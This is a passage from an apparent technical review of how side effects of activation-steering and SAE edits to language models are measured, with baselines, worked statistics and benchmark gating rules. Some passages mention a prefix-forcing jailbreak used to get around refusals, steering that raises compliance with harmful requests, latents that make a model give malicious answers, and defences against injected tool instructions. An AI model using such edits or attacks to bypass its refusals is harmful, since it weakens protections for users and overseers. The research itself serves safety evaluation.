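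Each edit ran on 96 prompts at five strengths, with four answers at each strength. At these strengths, the text remained coherent and its perplexity rose by at most 20%. Another language model, Gemma-4-31B, rated every answer on every behaviour, usually from 1 to 4.

For each prompt, the researchers fitted a straight line to the ratings. If $s$ is the rating at strength $\alpha$, and $\bar{\alpha}$ is the average strength, the line's slope is

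$$\beta = \frac{\sum (\alpha - \bar{\alpha})\, s}{\sum (\alpha - \bar{\alpha})^2}$$

Suppose the strengths are −0.02, −0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.02, and the average ratings for initiative are 2.0, 2.1, 2.1, 2.3 and 2.5. The slope is 0.012/0.001 = 12 points per unit of strength. The strengths span 0.04, so the edit raises initiative by 12 × 0.04 = 0.48 points over the full range. Averaging over the 96 prompts gives the side effect of one behaviour on another.

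To judge whether a side effect is real, the researchers divide the average slope by its standard error, which depends on how much the slopes vary between prompts. If the 96 slopes average 0.2 points with a standard deviation of 0.6, the standard error is $0.6/\sqrt{96} = 0.061$ and the ratio is 3.3. An effect counts as significant only if this ratio passes a threshold that allows for the thousands of pairs tested. This design could typically detect effects of about 0.10 to 0.12 points.

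Steering in random directions tested whether any disturbance would change the ratings. Even at 7.5 times the usual strength, it changed them by only about 0.007 points. The check covered only six test conditions and one random seed, but the change is tiny compared with the measured side effects.

Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs had a significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median size was 0.20 to 0.25 points, but some were much larger. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering for clearer explanations of policies raised initiative by 1.09 points.

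One pattern explains about 64% of the variance in side effects in each model. Edits that make answers more elaborate increase initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching and reduce brevity, while edits that make answers terse do the opposite. Response length accounts for at most 19% of the variation in side effects, so the pattern isn't just the judge reacting to longer answers. When the same judge rated unsteered answers, the main pattern explained only about 10% of the variance, so overlap between the rating questions doesn't explain the result either.

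Checking whether an edit makes answers more elaborate should catch many of the largest side effects. It would miss many others, because about half of the significant side effects are due more to other patterns. In the Gemma models, many of the effects on safety behaviours are in this group.

All of these results depend on the judge. A second language model's ratings largely matched the judge's, with a rank correlation of 0.93 on the answers both rated. One of the researchers also rated examples of 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, but these ratings matched less consistently, reaching the team's target rank correlation of 0.70 for only four behaviours.

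### Why similar directions are a poor guide

A high cosine similarity between two behaviours' directions suggests that steering one will change the other, but it can't fully predict side effects, because it is the same whichever behaviour is steered and the side effects can differ. Among pairs where each behaviour significantly affected the other, Ong and colleagues found that 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. In Gemma-3-4B, steering for thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering for disclosure of uncertainty made it less thorough. Cosine similarity gives the same prediction for both effects, so the prediction must be wrong for at least one of them. Noise probably doesn't explain the opposite signs, because they usually appeared again when the researchers split the prompts in half.

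Ordinary cosine similarity explained 6% of the variance in side effects in Gemma-3-4B, 1% in Gemma-3-12B and 19% in Qwen, on behaviours that weren't used to fit the forecast. Adjusting the directions for how activations normally vary raised this to 21% and 23% in the Gemma models but didn't help in Qwen. A developer would have to measure the side effects to know which version to use, and the forecast was supposed to replace those measurements.

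The similarity also depends on which layer we measure it in. In *ORBIT* (2026), the directions for the same two attributes were nearly perpendicular in some layers and strongly opposed in others.

Some evidence does support cosine similarity, though. In *PERSONA* (2026), steering a model to be nervous also made it more careless, as the overlap between the two directions would suggest. The side effect was 18% as large as the intended effect.

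Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, found that a steering vector's cosine similarity to a model's refusal direction predicts how steering affects safety. They steered behaviours such as sycophancy and measured how often the models then complied with harmful requests. The effect was clearest when each request included an instruction to begin the answer with a set sentence, a simple way to get around refusals. In that setting, cosine similarity explained at least 85% of the variance in how steering changed compliance in five of the six models, but only 2% in the smallest model.

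Ong and colleagues ran a similar check and found no positive correlation between similarity to the refusal direction and the measured change in refusal. Both studies used Qwen2.5-7B, so the choice of model can't fully explain the disagreement, but the prompts might. The 85% comes from harmful requests with an attack added, where a small shift may be enough to change the answer. Five of Ong and colleagues' six prompt sets contain other kinds of requests, such as coding questions, where refusal is rare. The two teams also calculated the refusal direction differently.

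The 85% also rests on few data points. Judging from the correlation and p-value that Li and colleagues report for the smallest model, they tested only about nine steering directions. Those directions fell into two groups, one aligned with refusal and one opposed to it. The result is good evidence that cosine similarity can separate the two groups in that setting, but weaker evidence that it can rank directions within a group.

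Even where cosine similarity predicts a side effect, the overlap between directions may not be the main cause. When Li and colleagues removed the part of each steering direction that lay along the refusal direction, the average effect on safety fell by only 15% to 25% in the five larger models. They suggest that refusal involves several directions, and that later layers may restore some of the overlap. In a similar test, *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) removed the overlap between the directions for a targeted and an untargeted behaviour. Steering could still produce the untargeted behaviour, in up to 80% of cases. Making directions perpendicular, as Erogullari and colleagues did for images, therefore does not guarantee that an edit will have no side effects.

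### A forecast from unsteered text

Ong and colleagues improve on cosine similarity by representing the steered behaviour and the affected behaviour in different ways. Their method uses between 1,288 and 2,039 unsteered answers from each model:

1. For each behaviour $j$, train a linear probe $r_j$ to predict the judge's rating from activations four or five layers after the edit.
2. Fit a linear map $W$ that predicts those later activations from the activations at the layer to be edited.
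3. Apply the map to the steering direction $v_i$ and read the result with the probe. The forecast is $(W v_i) \cdot r_j$.

A positive forecast means that steering behaviour $i$ should increase behaviour $j$. A larger forecast, positive or negative, suggests a stronger effect.

The predicted effect of steering A on B can differ from the predicted effect of steering B on A. Suppose $W$ leaves activations unchanged, the steering directions for A and B are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and their probes are $(1, -0.5)$ and $(0.5, 1)$. Steering A should then raise B by $(1, 0) \cdot (0.5, 1) = 0.5$, while steering B should lower A by 0.5. The cosine similarity between the two steering directions is zero, so a forecast based on it would show no effect in either case.

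The table compares forecasts for behaviours whose measured side effects the method had not used. Each value is the rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects.

| Forecast | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Adjusted cosine similarity | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Probe without the map | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Probe with the map | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
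| Probe on the actual steered activations | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Copying the most similar measured behaviour | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The map helps in all three models, but the correlations are modest, at 0.35 to 0.39, compared with the maximum of 0.83 to 0.91 that measurement noise would allow. These results leave out behaviours that the probes couldn't read reliably. With all 67 behaviours included, the correlations fall to between 0.22 and 0.30, and in Gemma-3-12B the probe does slightly better without the map.

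Most of the error comes from the probes. Using real activations from the edited model instead of the map's predictions clearly improves the forecast only in Gemma-3-12B. Refitting the probes with measured side effects raised the correlations to between 0.65 and 0.70, so the steered activations contain much more information about side effects than probes trained on ordinary text can extract.

Cosine similarity is more useful when someone has already measured the side effects of many edits in the same model. A developer can then find the measured direction most similar to the new one and use its side effects as the prediction, as in the last row of the table. This works better than the map but requires those earlier measurements.

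### Right about the sign, but not about the size

The map correctly predicts the sign of 68% to 78% of the side effects in the tenth it expects to be largest, depending on the model. Always guessing the more common sign would be right in 50% to 58% of cases. Ordinary cosine similarity gets 66% to 75% right on its own top tenth. The map is slightly ahead in all three models, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance. More clearly, it ranks side effects better and covers behaviours that have no working steering direction.

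When the map flags a side effect that is in fact among the largest tenth, its predicted sign is correct at least 90% of the time. However, the tenth of side effects that the map predicts will be largest includes only 18% to 23% of those that actually are. A developer who tested only the flagged behaviours would miss about four in five of the largest side effects.

Large side effects are easier to find by checking which behaviours tend to change under any edit. The affected behaviour alone explains 34% to 49% of the variance in the size of side effects, while the steered behaviour alone explains 5% to 15%. For each new edit, Ong and colleagues picked the five behaviours that had changed most on average under other edits. Between 42% and 54% of these picks were among the largest effects, compared with 25% to 34% for the map's top five. Initiative and example generation appear repeatedly among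 the strongest effects in Gemma-3-4B, so they are worth testing after any edit to that model. The averages require measurements from earlier edits and cannot predict whether a new edit will raise or lower a behaviour.

### Choosing SAE latents with fewer side effects

A developer who steers with an SAE often has several latents to choose from, so even a rough forecast of side effects could help. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* studies 300 latents in each of four models and predicts their side effects from properties known before steering, such as how similar a latent's direction is to those of other latents and how much it would directly change the logits. It measures side effects as the number of latents in a later layer that change noticeably, divided by the size of the edit's effect on the output.

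The test involved steering latents that the predictor had not seen, on new text. In Llama-3.1-8B, the latents predicted to have the fewest side effects had 26% fewer by this measure than those predicted to have the most. The reduction was 13% in GPT-2-small and 4% in Gemma-2-2B, and there was no clear difference in Pythia-70M. Each group had only 25 to 32 latents.

Crowding among latent directions was the best predictor of side effects in GPT-2-small, while the direct effect on the logits was the best predictor in Pythia-70M and Llama-3.1-8B. With an SAE four times as large for the same Llama model, choosing latents by their predicted side effects no longer reliably reduced the actual ones. A developer would therefore have to refit and retest the predictor for each SAE, which requires steering a sample of its latents first.

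## What should an edited model be compared with?

A side effect is a difference between the edited model and some reference, so its meaning depends on the reference chosen. Suppose an edit that makes a chatbot more cheerful also lowers its accuracy on maths problems by 8 points. The loss might come from the cheerfulness, from disturbing the layer at all, or from quirks of the texts used to find the direction, and testing each explanation requires a different comparison.

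### The unedited model on the same prompts

Comparing the edited model with the unedited one gives the total change, which is what users will notice. Both models should answer the same prompts, which removes much of the noise. Suppose the unedited model gets 160 of 200 questions right and the edited one gets 156. If they had answered different questions, the standard error of this 2-point difference would be about 4 points. If they answered the same questions, and 8 answers went from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right, the standard error is about 1.7 points, because only the answers that changed affect the difference. Some answers may also change without any edit if the model samples its words at random, so it helps to run the unedited model twice to see how many do.

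An edited model should be compared with one that differs only in the edit. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) steered models whose weights they had stored in fewer bits to save memory. With 4-bit weights, Mistral-7B's accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems fell from 54.5% to 36.5% before any steering, while the other three models lost only 2 to 5 points from compression. Comparing the steered 4-bit Mistral-7B with the uncompressed original would make that 18-point loss look like an effect of the edit.

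If an edited model's score doesn't change, the edit may barely have been applied during the test. Bhandari and Wade edited only the last token at each step of generation, so on an MMLU question, which was scored in a single step, the edit was applied just once. Accuracy stayed flat at every edit strength. When they edited all the tokens instead, accuracy fell from 80% to 36%.

### A random direction of equal length

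Evaluators replace the concept direction with a random one to find out how much change any edit of the same size would cause. They draw a random number for each activation, scale the resulting vector to the length of the real edit, and apply it at the same layer and tokens. If random edits do as much harm as the real one, the harm has little to do with the concept.

Random edits rarely produce the intended behaviour, as Sakata and colleagues found with concept hierarchies. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports an average gain of 0.124 in the target behaviour for real steering directions and almost none for random ones of the same length. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), a direction for analogies raised Gemma-2-9B's score from about 3.2 to 3.9, while random directions left it unchanged. But these results only cover whether an edit produces the intended behaviour, and a random edit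 that fails to do so can still damage the model.

The damage from random edits varies widely between studies. In tests by Ong and colleagues, random edits hardly changed the models' behaviour ratings. *The Rogue Scalpel* found that they could raise compliance with harmful requests from 0% to between 1% and 13%. *CounterSteer* (2026) tested an edit meant to stop models from obeying instructions hidden in text returned by their tools. Edits of the same size in two random directions hurt performance on ordinary tasks more than the real edit did, so much of the real edit's damage probably came from its size.

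*Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (2026) steered models that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and tested 20 random directions for comparison. Some random edits changed the F1 score a lot. For one model, CheXOne, the effects of all three kinds of steering direction fell within or near the range of the random ones. The researchers kept the threshold for diagnosing pneumonia fixed, so an edit that raised the model's score for every image could change many diagnoses without changing the images' order from least to most suspicious.

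A concept edit needs to be compared with edits along several random directions. If the concept's direction is no more harmful than $K$ random ones, it will still appear the most harmful with probability $1/(K+1)$. That probability is one in six with five random directions and one in twenty with 19. Fewer than 19 may be enough to estimate an average. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) measured one effect relative to each of five random directions and got values between 4.84 and 5.06.

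### Random directions in busy and quiet parts of a layer

A random edit may also do too little damage to be a fair comparison. Suppose a layer has 1,000 perpendicular directions, and an edit of a given length does 50 units of damage along any of 10 busy directions and 0.5 units along any of the others. If damage grows with the square of the edit's length, as in the measure of Nguyen and colleagues, a random edit of the same length does about 1 unit, the average across all the directions. A concept edit along a busy direction does 50 times as much damage, but so would any other edit of that length along the same direction.

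In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) kept the length of the steered activations and their similarity to the concept direction fixed, and rotated the remaining part by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). Rotating it towards random directions raised perplexity by 15% to 21%, and towards the main axes of variation by 32% to 43%. They tested only two cases of each kind, so the exact sizes of these increases are uncertain.

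*SteerCheck* (2026) also compares the real edit with edits along random directions drawn from within the layer's eight main axes of variation. If the real edit does more harm than these, the harm is probably not due only to editing where the layer varies most.

### Why layer, scale and strength matter

An edit of a given length can be huge in one model and tiny in another. Bhandari and Wade measured the average length of the activations at the layers they steered. It was 9.4 in Llama-3.1-8B, 10.4 in Mistral-7B, 267 in Qwen2.5-7B and 403 in Gemma-2-9B. A random edit of length 10 is therefore longer than a typical activation in Llama but only 2.5% as long in Gemma. Activations also grow longer in later layers, so the same edit becomes relatively smaller there. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) deals with this by setting the strength as a fraction $c$ of the activation's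 length:

$$z' = z + c\,\lVert z \rVert\, v$$

where $v$ has length one. Even with the same $c$, results can differ between layers. After an early edit, many later layers can amplify the disturbance or correct it, while a late edit has a more direct path to the output.

For small edits, output divergence grows roughly with the square of the edit's strength, so random directions that look harmless at low strength may do real damage at the strength actually used.

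How a method sets the strength of its edits also matters. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), the prompts didn't describe the task, which left a lot of room for improvement. At a fixed strength, the direction computed from examples raised GSM8K accuracy by 18 points on average, while a random one lowered it by 2. When training adjusted the strength to each context, the gains were 52 points for the computed direction and 50 for the random one, so most of the improvement apparently came from training the strengths. The random edits trained for GSM8K also lowered average accuracy over 11 tasks by 11 to 13 points. A random direction with a trained strength therefore no longer measures the effect of disturbance alone.

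### A direction from shuffled labels

A concept direction reflects both the concept and the texts used to find it. To separate the two, evaluators can keep the texts and randomise the labels. If $d_i$ is the difference in activations between the two texts of pair $i$, the shuffled direction in *SteerCheck* is

$$v_{\text{shuf}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \epsilon_i d_i$$

where each $\epsilon_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random. After rescaling to the length of the real edit, this direction tests whether the labels matter. If it lowers maths accuracy as much as the real direction does, the loss probably comes from how these texts vary and not from cheerfulness. SteerScope includes a similar control.

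But *SteerCheck* warns that the shuffled direction may still resemble the real one. Suppose each difference has a shared part of length 1, which represents the concept, and an individual part of length 3. Averaging 100 differences with random signs typically shrinks these to about 0.1 and 0.3. Rescaling enlarges both, so the shuffled direction overlaps with the concept by about 0.3, either positively or negatively. Using more pairs doesn't help, because both parts shrink by the same factor.

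Half of the shuffled directions would therefore strengthen the concept a little, and half would weaken it. Their average efficacy could be near zero, as it was in *How Far Can You Steer?*, even if individual directions had an effect. Evaluators should report each direction's overlap. They could also flip the signs of exactly half the pairs, which cancels the shared part.

### The SAE's unedited reconstruction

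Some SAE edits replace the original activations $z$ with a reconstruction $\hat{z}$ and change a latent along the way. If $e = z - \hat{z}$ is the reconstruction error and $\Delta$ is the change from the latent, the later layers receive

$$\hat{z} + \Delta = z + \Delta - e$$

Comparing the edited model with the unedited model measures the combined effect of $\Delta$ and of losing $e$. The fair reference for the concept edit is the model run on $\hat{z}$, with the SAE in place and no latent changed.

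For example, suppose accuracy is 70% in the unedited model, 64% with the unedited reconstruction and 61% with the edited one. The reconstruction lowers accuracy by 6 points, and changing the latent lowers it by 3 more. Someone asking whether the latent is specific to its concept needs the 3-point figure, while someone deciding whether to use the edited model needs the full 9 points, because users will experience both losses. If the edit adds $e$ back, or adds the latent's direction to the original activations, the unedited model is the right reference.

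Sprejer and colleagues compared Auto Steer with the unedited model, with prompting alone, and with prompting and Auto Steer combined. None of these conditions isolates the effect of reconstruction. If the tool replaces the original activations with the SAE's reconstruction, some of the lost accuracy might come from that replacement rather than from the chosen latents.

### Comparing methods at equal efficacy

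A weak edit usually does little harm, so a method can look safe just because someone applied it weakly. Suppose a paper tests method A at a strength where 40% of answers show the desired behaviour, and method B at a strength where 80% do. A lowers accuracy by 2 points and B by 8, so A seems safer. Testing both methods at several strengths gives a different picture:

| Answers with the behaviour | Accuracy lost with A | Accuracy lost with B |
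|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2 points | 1 point |
| 60% | 7 points | 3 points |
| 80% | 15 points | 8 points |

At equal efficacy, A does about twice as much damage. A would still have looked better in the original results if the loss had been divided by the efficacy, because damage grows faster than efficacy.

Bhandari and Wade matched efficacy by choosing a level part of the way between the unedited model's behaviour and the strongest effect they measured. For each compressed model, they found the strength that reached this level and compared the loss of maths accuracy at that strength. When they steered for positive sentiment, the loss with 8-bit weights was 1 point smaller than with uncompressed weights, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.6 points smaller to 0.7 points larger. The 4-bit results were too uncertain to show whether compression made a difference. They also lowered the efficacy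 level until the uncompressed model lost less than 10 points, so the findings apply to fairly mild edits.

The same procedure failed when they steered for the length of the reasoning. At high strengths, the models produced empty or endless answers. The procedure counted a total failure as a length of zero, which was often the most extreme effect it found. The average loss of accuracy was 53 points where at least 30% of answers near the matched strength had failed, and 8 points where fewer than 5% had. Bhandari and Wade then ignored strengths at which more than 10% of answers failed, which moved the comparison to a range where steering still worked.

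Matching at a single level may not settle which method is better, because the order can change with strength. Aparin and Gaintseva compared edits that keep the activation's length with edits that increase it by 20%. They matched the edits on the cosine similarity between the steered activations and the concept direction. The table shows the change in task score in percentage points, and perplexity as a multiple of the unedited model's:

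| Cosine similarity | Task score, same length | Task score, 20% longer | Perplexity, same length | Perplexity, 20% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +1.6 | +0.8 | 1.10 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | +6.0 | +6.0 | 1.71 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | +6.7 | +7.3 | 7.98 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | +3.5 | +4.8 | 151.8 | 83.5 |

Keeping the activations at their original length is slightly better at 0.1, but letting them get longer does much less harm at 0.7. The first row also shows that edits with equal similarity inside the network can differ in efficacy at the output. Both edits lose efficacy between 0.5 and 0.7, so two strengths can have the same efficacy and very different side effects. Plotting side effects against efficacy over the whole range shows all of this.

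### Prompting and fine-tuning

A model with edited activations should be compared with prompted and fine-tuned versions of the same model, because prompting or fine-tuning might produce the same behaviour with less harm. For a fair comparison, each method should change the behaviour by the same amount. Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting has the best overall balance. On Llama 70B, though, the prompt preserved accuracy but raised the behaviour score by an average of only 0.02 points out of 5, while Auto Steer raised it by 0.48.

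Combining the prompt with Auto Steer is a more informative condition. On Llama 8B, the combination had a behaviour score of 3.86 and an accuracy of 52.9%, compared with 3.34 and 46.3% for Auto Steer alone. Both scores improved, but accuracy was still well below the unedited model's 64.1%. On the 70B model, the combination was more accurate than Auto Steer alone but had less effect on behaviour.

The results of Yang and colleagues include some methods that happened to reach similar efficacy. These are changes from the unedited Gemma-2-2B on English instructions, with each score on a scale from 0 to 2:

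| Method | Concept gain | Relevance loss | Fluency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| S-PSR | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |

S-PSR is the single-layer version of A-PSR, and FLAS trains a network to move the activations in several steps. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small addition to its weights. The fixed prompt did less harm than the two edits with similar efficacy, and LoRA did much less harm than FLAS. These figures cover only relevance and fluency on 50 concepts, so the ranking could differ for other side effects.

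The quality of the prompt also matters, because an edit that outperforms a weak prompt may not outperform a better one. SteerScope's main prompting baseline, which tailors the prompt to each concept, had a larger gain (0.96) and a smaller loss of relevance (0.11) than the fixed prompt.

Methods also differ in how much training data they need. On the 9B model, HyperSteer and DiffMean kept a relatively large share of their effect with only a few examples per concept, while LoRA and A-PSR needed more. Developers with little data should repeat the comparison with the number of examples they have.

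## How much side effect is acceptable?

Almost every concept edit has some side effects, and there is no standard rule for how much is acceptable. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) notes that users currently set the edit strength by ad hoc tuning. Published evaluations mostly use one of four rules: a fixed cap on the loss, the strongest edit before the text breaks down, a combined score, or a full trade-off curve.

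Which method ranks higher can depend on the rule. Suppose method A has an efficacy of 0.90 and retains 0.60 of the model's other performance, while method B has an efficacy of 0.60 and retains 0.85. A has the higher harmonic mean, 0.72 to 0.70, but the two would tie if B retained 0.90. Under a 20% cap on the loss of other performance, A fails because it loses 40%, while B passes because it loses 15%. If the rule also requires an efficacy of at least 0.70, both methods fail. A plot of side effects against efficacy doesn't settle the choice, because A has higher efficacy and B has smaller side effects.

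### A fixed cap on the loss

Karvonen and colleagues set a strict limit on side effects in one *SAEBench* test, which measures how well SAE edits remove dangerous biological knowledge from a language model. For each SAE, they try 16 combinations of settings and keep only those that leave the model's accuracy above 0.99 on four unrelated MMLU subjects. The SAE's score is the model's lowest accuracy on the dangerous biology questions under the remaining settings.

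The unedited model's accuracy on this test is 1, because Karvonen and colleagues use only questions that it answers correctly whatever the order of the options. If 300 such questions remain, an edited model may get at most two wrong. It can't make up for new errors by correcting old ones, because the unedited model made none. The researchers chose these questions to reduce noise, but they give no reason for the 0.99 threshold. *AbsTopK* (2025) reuses it to compare newer SAEs.

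*How Far Can You Steer?* compares caps of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points on the drop in a model's score on each of three multiple-choice tests. It covers four chat models and seven behaviours, each steered up and down, for a total of 56 combinations. For each combination, the study picks the strength with the largest effect on the behaviour among those that keep the drop on every test within the cap, even at the pessimistic end of its confidence interval. It then tests that strength on new questions.

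| Cap | Combinations with a qualifying edit | Edits that still worked and stayed within the cap on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

At the 1-point cap, 23 of the 24 edits still changed the behaviour on new questions, so most of the failures came from the ability tests. But those failures may not reflect real damage. Suppose an edit changes 4% of the answers, half from wrong to right and half from right to wrong. Accuracy stays the same, but with 1,500 questions the 95% interval extends about 1 point in each direction, so the edit just misses the cap. Edits that qualified in the first round through a lucky draw of questions will also tend to do worse on the next draw.

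A cap limits only the side effects that its tests measure. With the 3-point cap, accuracy on GSM8K, which was not one of the three protected tests, fell by 10 points on average, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6%. Similarly, the cap that Santurkar and colleagues placed on the loss of average accuracy could miss a severe drop in accuracy on a small class.

### The strongest edit before the text breaks down

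*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI study, looks for SAE latents that make GPT-4o give malicious answers. For each of 40 promising latents, the researchers tried 15 strengths, from 0.05 to 0.75 times the typical scale of the activations. They kept the highest strength at which at most 10% of the answers were incoherent.

The paper gives no reason for choosing 10%, but another of its experiments shows why some limit is needed. Models fine-tuned on certain human-written texts appeared to give many malicious answers. Among models with less than 5% incoherent answers, the rate of malicious answers was below 1%. Much of the apparent malice was therefore probably garbled text.

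*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) keeps the 10% limit but picks the strength that produces the most misaligned answers rather than the highest strength. The two can differ because a behaviour may weaken before the text breaks down. Ong and colleagues instead allow perplexity to rise by at most 20%.

This kind of rule is suitable for finding out what a latent can do, but it is a poor test of harmlessness, because an edited model can invent facts or lose abilities while its text still reads well. A chatbot that wrote nonsense in one in ten answers would also be useless to most people.

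### AxBench's combined score

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) combine efficacy and side effects in one number. A language model rates each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept ($c$), how relevant it is to the instruction ($r$) and how fluent it is ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f}$$

If any rating is 0, the score is 0. Wu and colleagues chose this formula because it heavily penalises a poor result on any of the three.

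The formula also sets the trade-off between qualities. Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 score 1.5 in any order, so a faint trace of the concept in a fully relevant answer counts the same as a clear expression of it in a partly relevant one, and not every user would agree with that. The result also depends on whether the ratings are averaged across answers before or after the formula is applied. If one answer has the concept but ignores the instruction (2, 0, 2), and another does the reverse (0, 2, 2), both score 0, so their average is 0. Averaging the ratings first would give 1, 1 and 2, and a score of 1.2.

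For each of 500 concepts, Wu and colleagues try 14 strengths on five instructions, then score the best strength on five others. A choice based on five instructions is noisy, but scoring on new ones keeps lucky results from inflating the final score. Averaged over two layers in each of two Gemma models, prompting scored 0.894. The best editing method, ReFT-r1, scored 0.543. It trains one direction both to detect the concept and to produce it. Adding the difference between average activations scored 0.239, and SAE latents scored 0.165. A user can't tell from these totals whether a method failed to express the concept or spoiled the answer.

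### A curve with no cut-off

Wu and colleagues therefore also plot concept ratings against relevance ratings across all edit strengths. Stronger edits made answers less relevant with every method. As strength increased, concept ratings rose and then fell in the earlier layers, but mostly kept rising in the later ones. ReFT-r1 had the highest concept rating at any given level of relevance, so it was the best editing method on these two measures wherever a reader sets the limit for relevance.

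Yang and colleagues plot their composite side effect against concept expression in the same way and set no limit, so readers can judge which trade-offs are acceptable. In the separate plots for single abilities, some edits do better than the prompt over part of the range, although none did so on the composite. When two methods' curves cross, a user still has to decide how much of each side effect to accept.

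### FaithSteer-BENCH's gates

*FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, March 2026) combines several caps into a pass-or-fail test with three gates. It uses multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as refusal.

| Gate | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Control | The average probability of the target answer is at least 0.70 and has risen by at least 0.15. Accuracy on the behaviour has risen by at least 5 points. The variance across questions is at most 0.020. |
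| Utility | Accuracy on general tests has fallen by no more than 2 points. |
| Robustness | The target answer keeps at least 80% of its probability under the worst of several changes to the prompt. |

The changes to the prompt include giving the model a role, relabelling the options and encoding the question in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols. Ding and colleagues chose the thresholds from results on separate development data and apply the same ones to every method and model.

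For refusal, they report whether two editing methods, CAA and ITI, passed three gates in each of four models. ITI takes its direction from a trained classifier. All eight combinations of method and model failed the control gate, so none passed all three. CAA passed the utility gate in every model and ITI in none. Only CAA in Gemma-7B passed the robustness gate.

Some of these verdicts depend more on the thresholds than on the edits. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, CAA raised the probability of the target answer from 0.65 to 0.77, which meets the required level but not the required gain. In Gemma-7B, it raised the probability from 0.42 to 0.58, which meets the required gain but not the level. A model that starts above 0.85 can never pass, because the probability cannot rise by the required amount.

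The variance limit can also rule out a good edit. Judging by the published values, the variance is that of the change in the target answer's probability. Suppose that probability starts at 0.30 for half the questions and 0.90 for the other half, and an edit raises it to 0.95 for all of them. The changes are 0.65 and 0.05, so their variance is 0.09, more than four times the limit.

The single pass for robustness is also misleading, because the ratio favors edits that had little effect to begin with. With Base64, Gemma-7B's probability fell from 0.58 to 0.48, about what guessing between two options would give, but it passed because it kept 83% of its starting value. CAA in Llama-2-7B-Chat ended slightly higher, at 0.51, and failed because it had started from 0.77.

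ITI might also have passed the utility gate at a lower strength. The selection rule picks the strength with the most control, regardless of the effect on abilities, whereas *How Far Can You Steer?* applies its cap when choosing the strength. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that testing a single strength can't show the full trade-off. Their gates do show where an edit fails, which AxBench's combined score doesn't.

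### Why a non-significant loss does not prove safety

Many papers support a claim of "no damage" by reporting that the loss was not statistically significant. But a small test can miss a large loss. Suppose the edited and unedited models each answer a separate sample of 1,000 questions, and both get about 70% right. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3}{1000}} = 0.0205$$

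so the 95% interval is about ±4 points. Even if the two scores are identical, the edit might have cost nearly 4 points.

A non-inferiority test requires evidence that the edit is safe. The evaluator chooses a margin $m$, assumes that the true loss is at least $m$, and accepts the edit only if the data contradict this assumption. In practice, the upper confidence bound on the loss has to be below $m$. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) recommends such tests when a new model has some practical advantage and the evaluator only needs to show that it isn't meaningfully worse.

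For example, suppose the original and edited models answer the same 1,000 questions. The edit turns 46 right answers wrong and 38 wrong answers right, so accuracy falls from 70.0% to 69.2%. The standard error of this paired difference is 0.92 points, and the one-sided 95% upper bound on the loss is $0.8 + 1.645 \times 0.92 = 2.3$ points. The edit passes with a margin of 3 points and fails with a margin of 2, although the difference would not be significant in an ordinary test. If each model had the same accuracy but answered a separate sample of 1,000 questions, the upper bound would be 4.2 points, and the edit would fail with both margins.

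A statistically significant loss can be small enough to accept. If an edit causes a loss of 0.5 points on 20,000 shared questions, and 8% of the answers change between right and wrong, the loss is clearly significant. But its upper bound is only 0.8 points, so the edit would pass if the allowed margin were 1 point.

### Choosing the margin and the number of questions

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines the margin as the largest difference that doesn't matter in practice, and requires evaluators to fix it before they see the data. It sets the margin for accuracy at 2 points because its own paired comparisons can't support a smaller one, but it recommends a smaller margin where a wrong action has serious consequences. An evaluator who needs a margin of half a point should therefore collect more questions rather than settle for 2 points. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*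 (2026) lets evaluators derive a margin from results, but only if they run the test on separate data.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original. None had set a numerical margin in advance. The problem is the same for edited models, because both kinds of claim concern small differences between two similar models. Singh gives a formula for the number of shared questions:

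$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 0.842)\,\sqrt{d}}{m}\right)^2$$

Here $d$ is the share of questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. For compressed models on MMLU, $d$ is typically 14%. At that value, a 2-point margin requires 2,164 questions, and a 1-point margin requires 8,656. Treating the two sets of answers as independent would raise the requirement for a 2-point margin to 7,727. An edit may change more or fewer answers than compression does, so evaluators should measure $d$ for their own edit.

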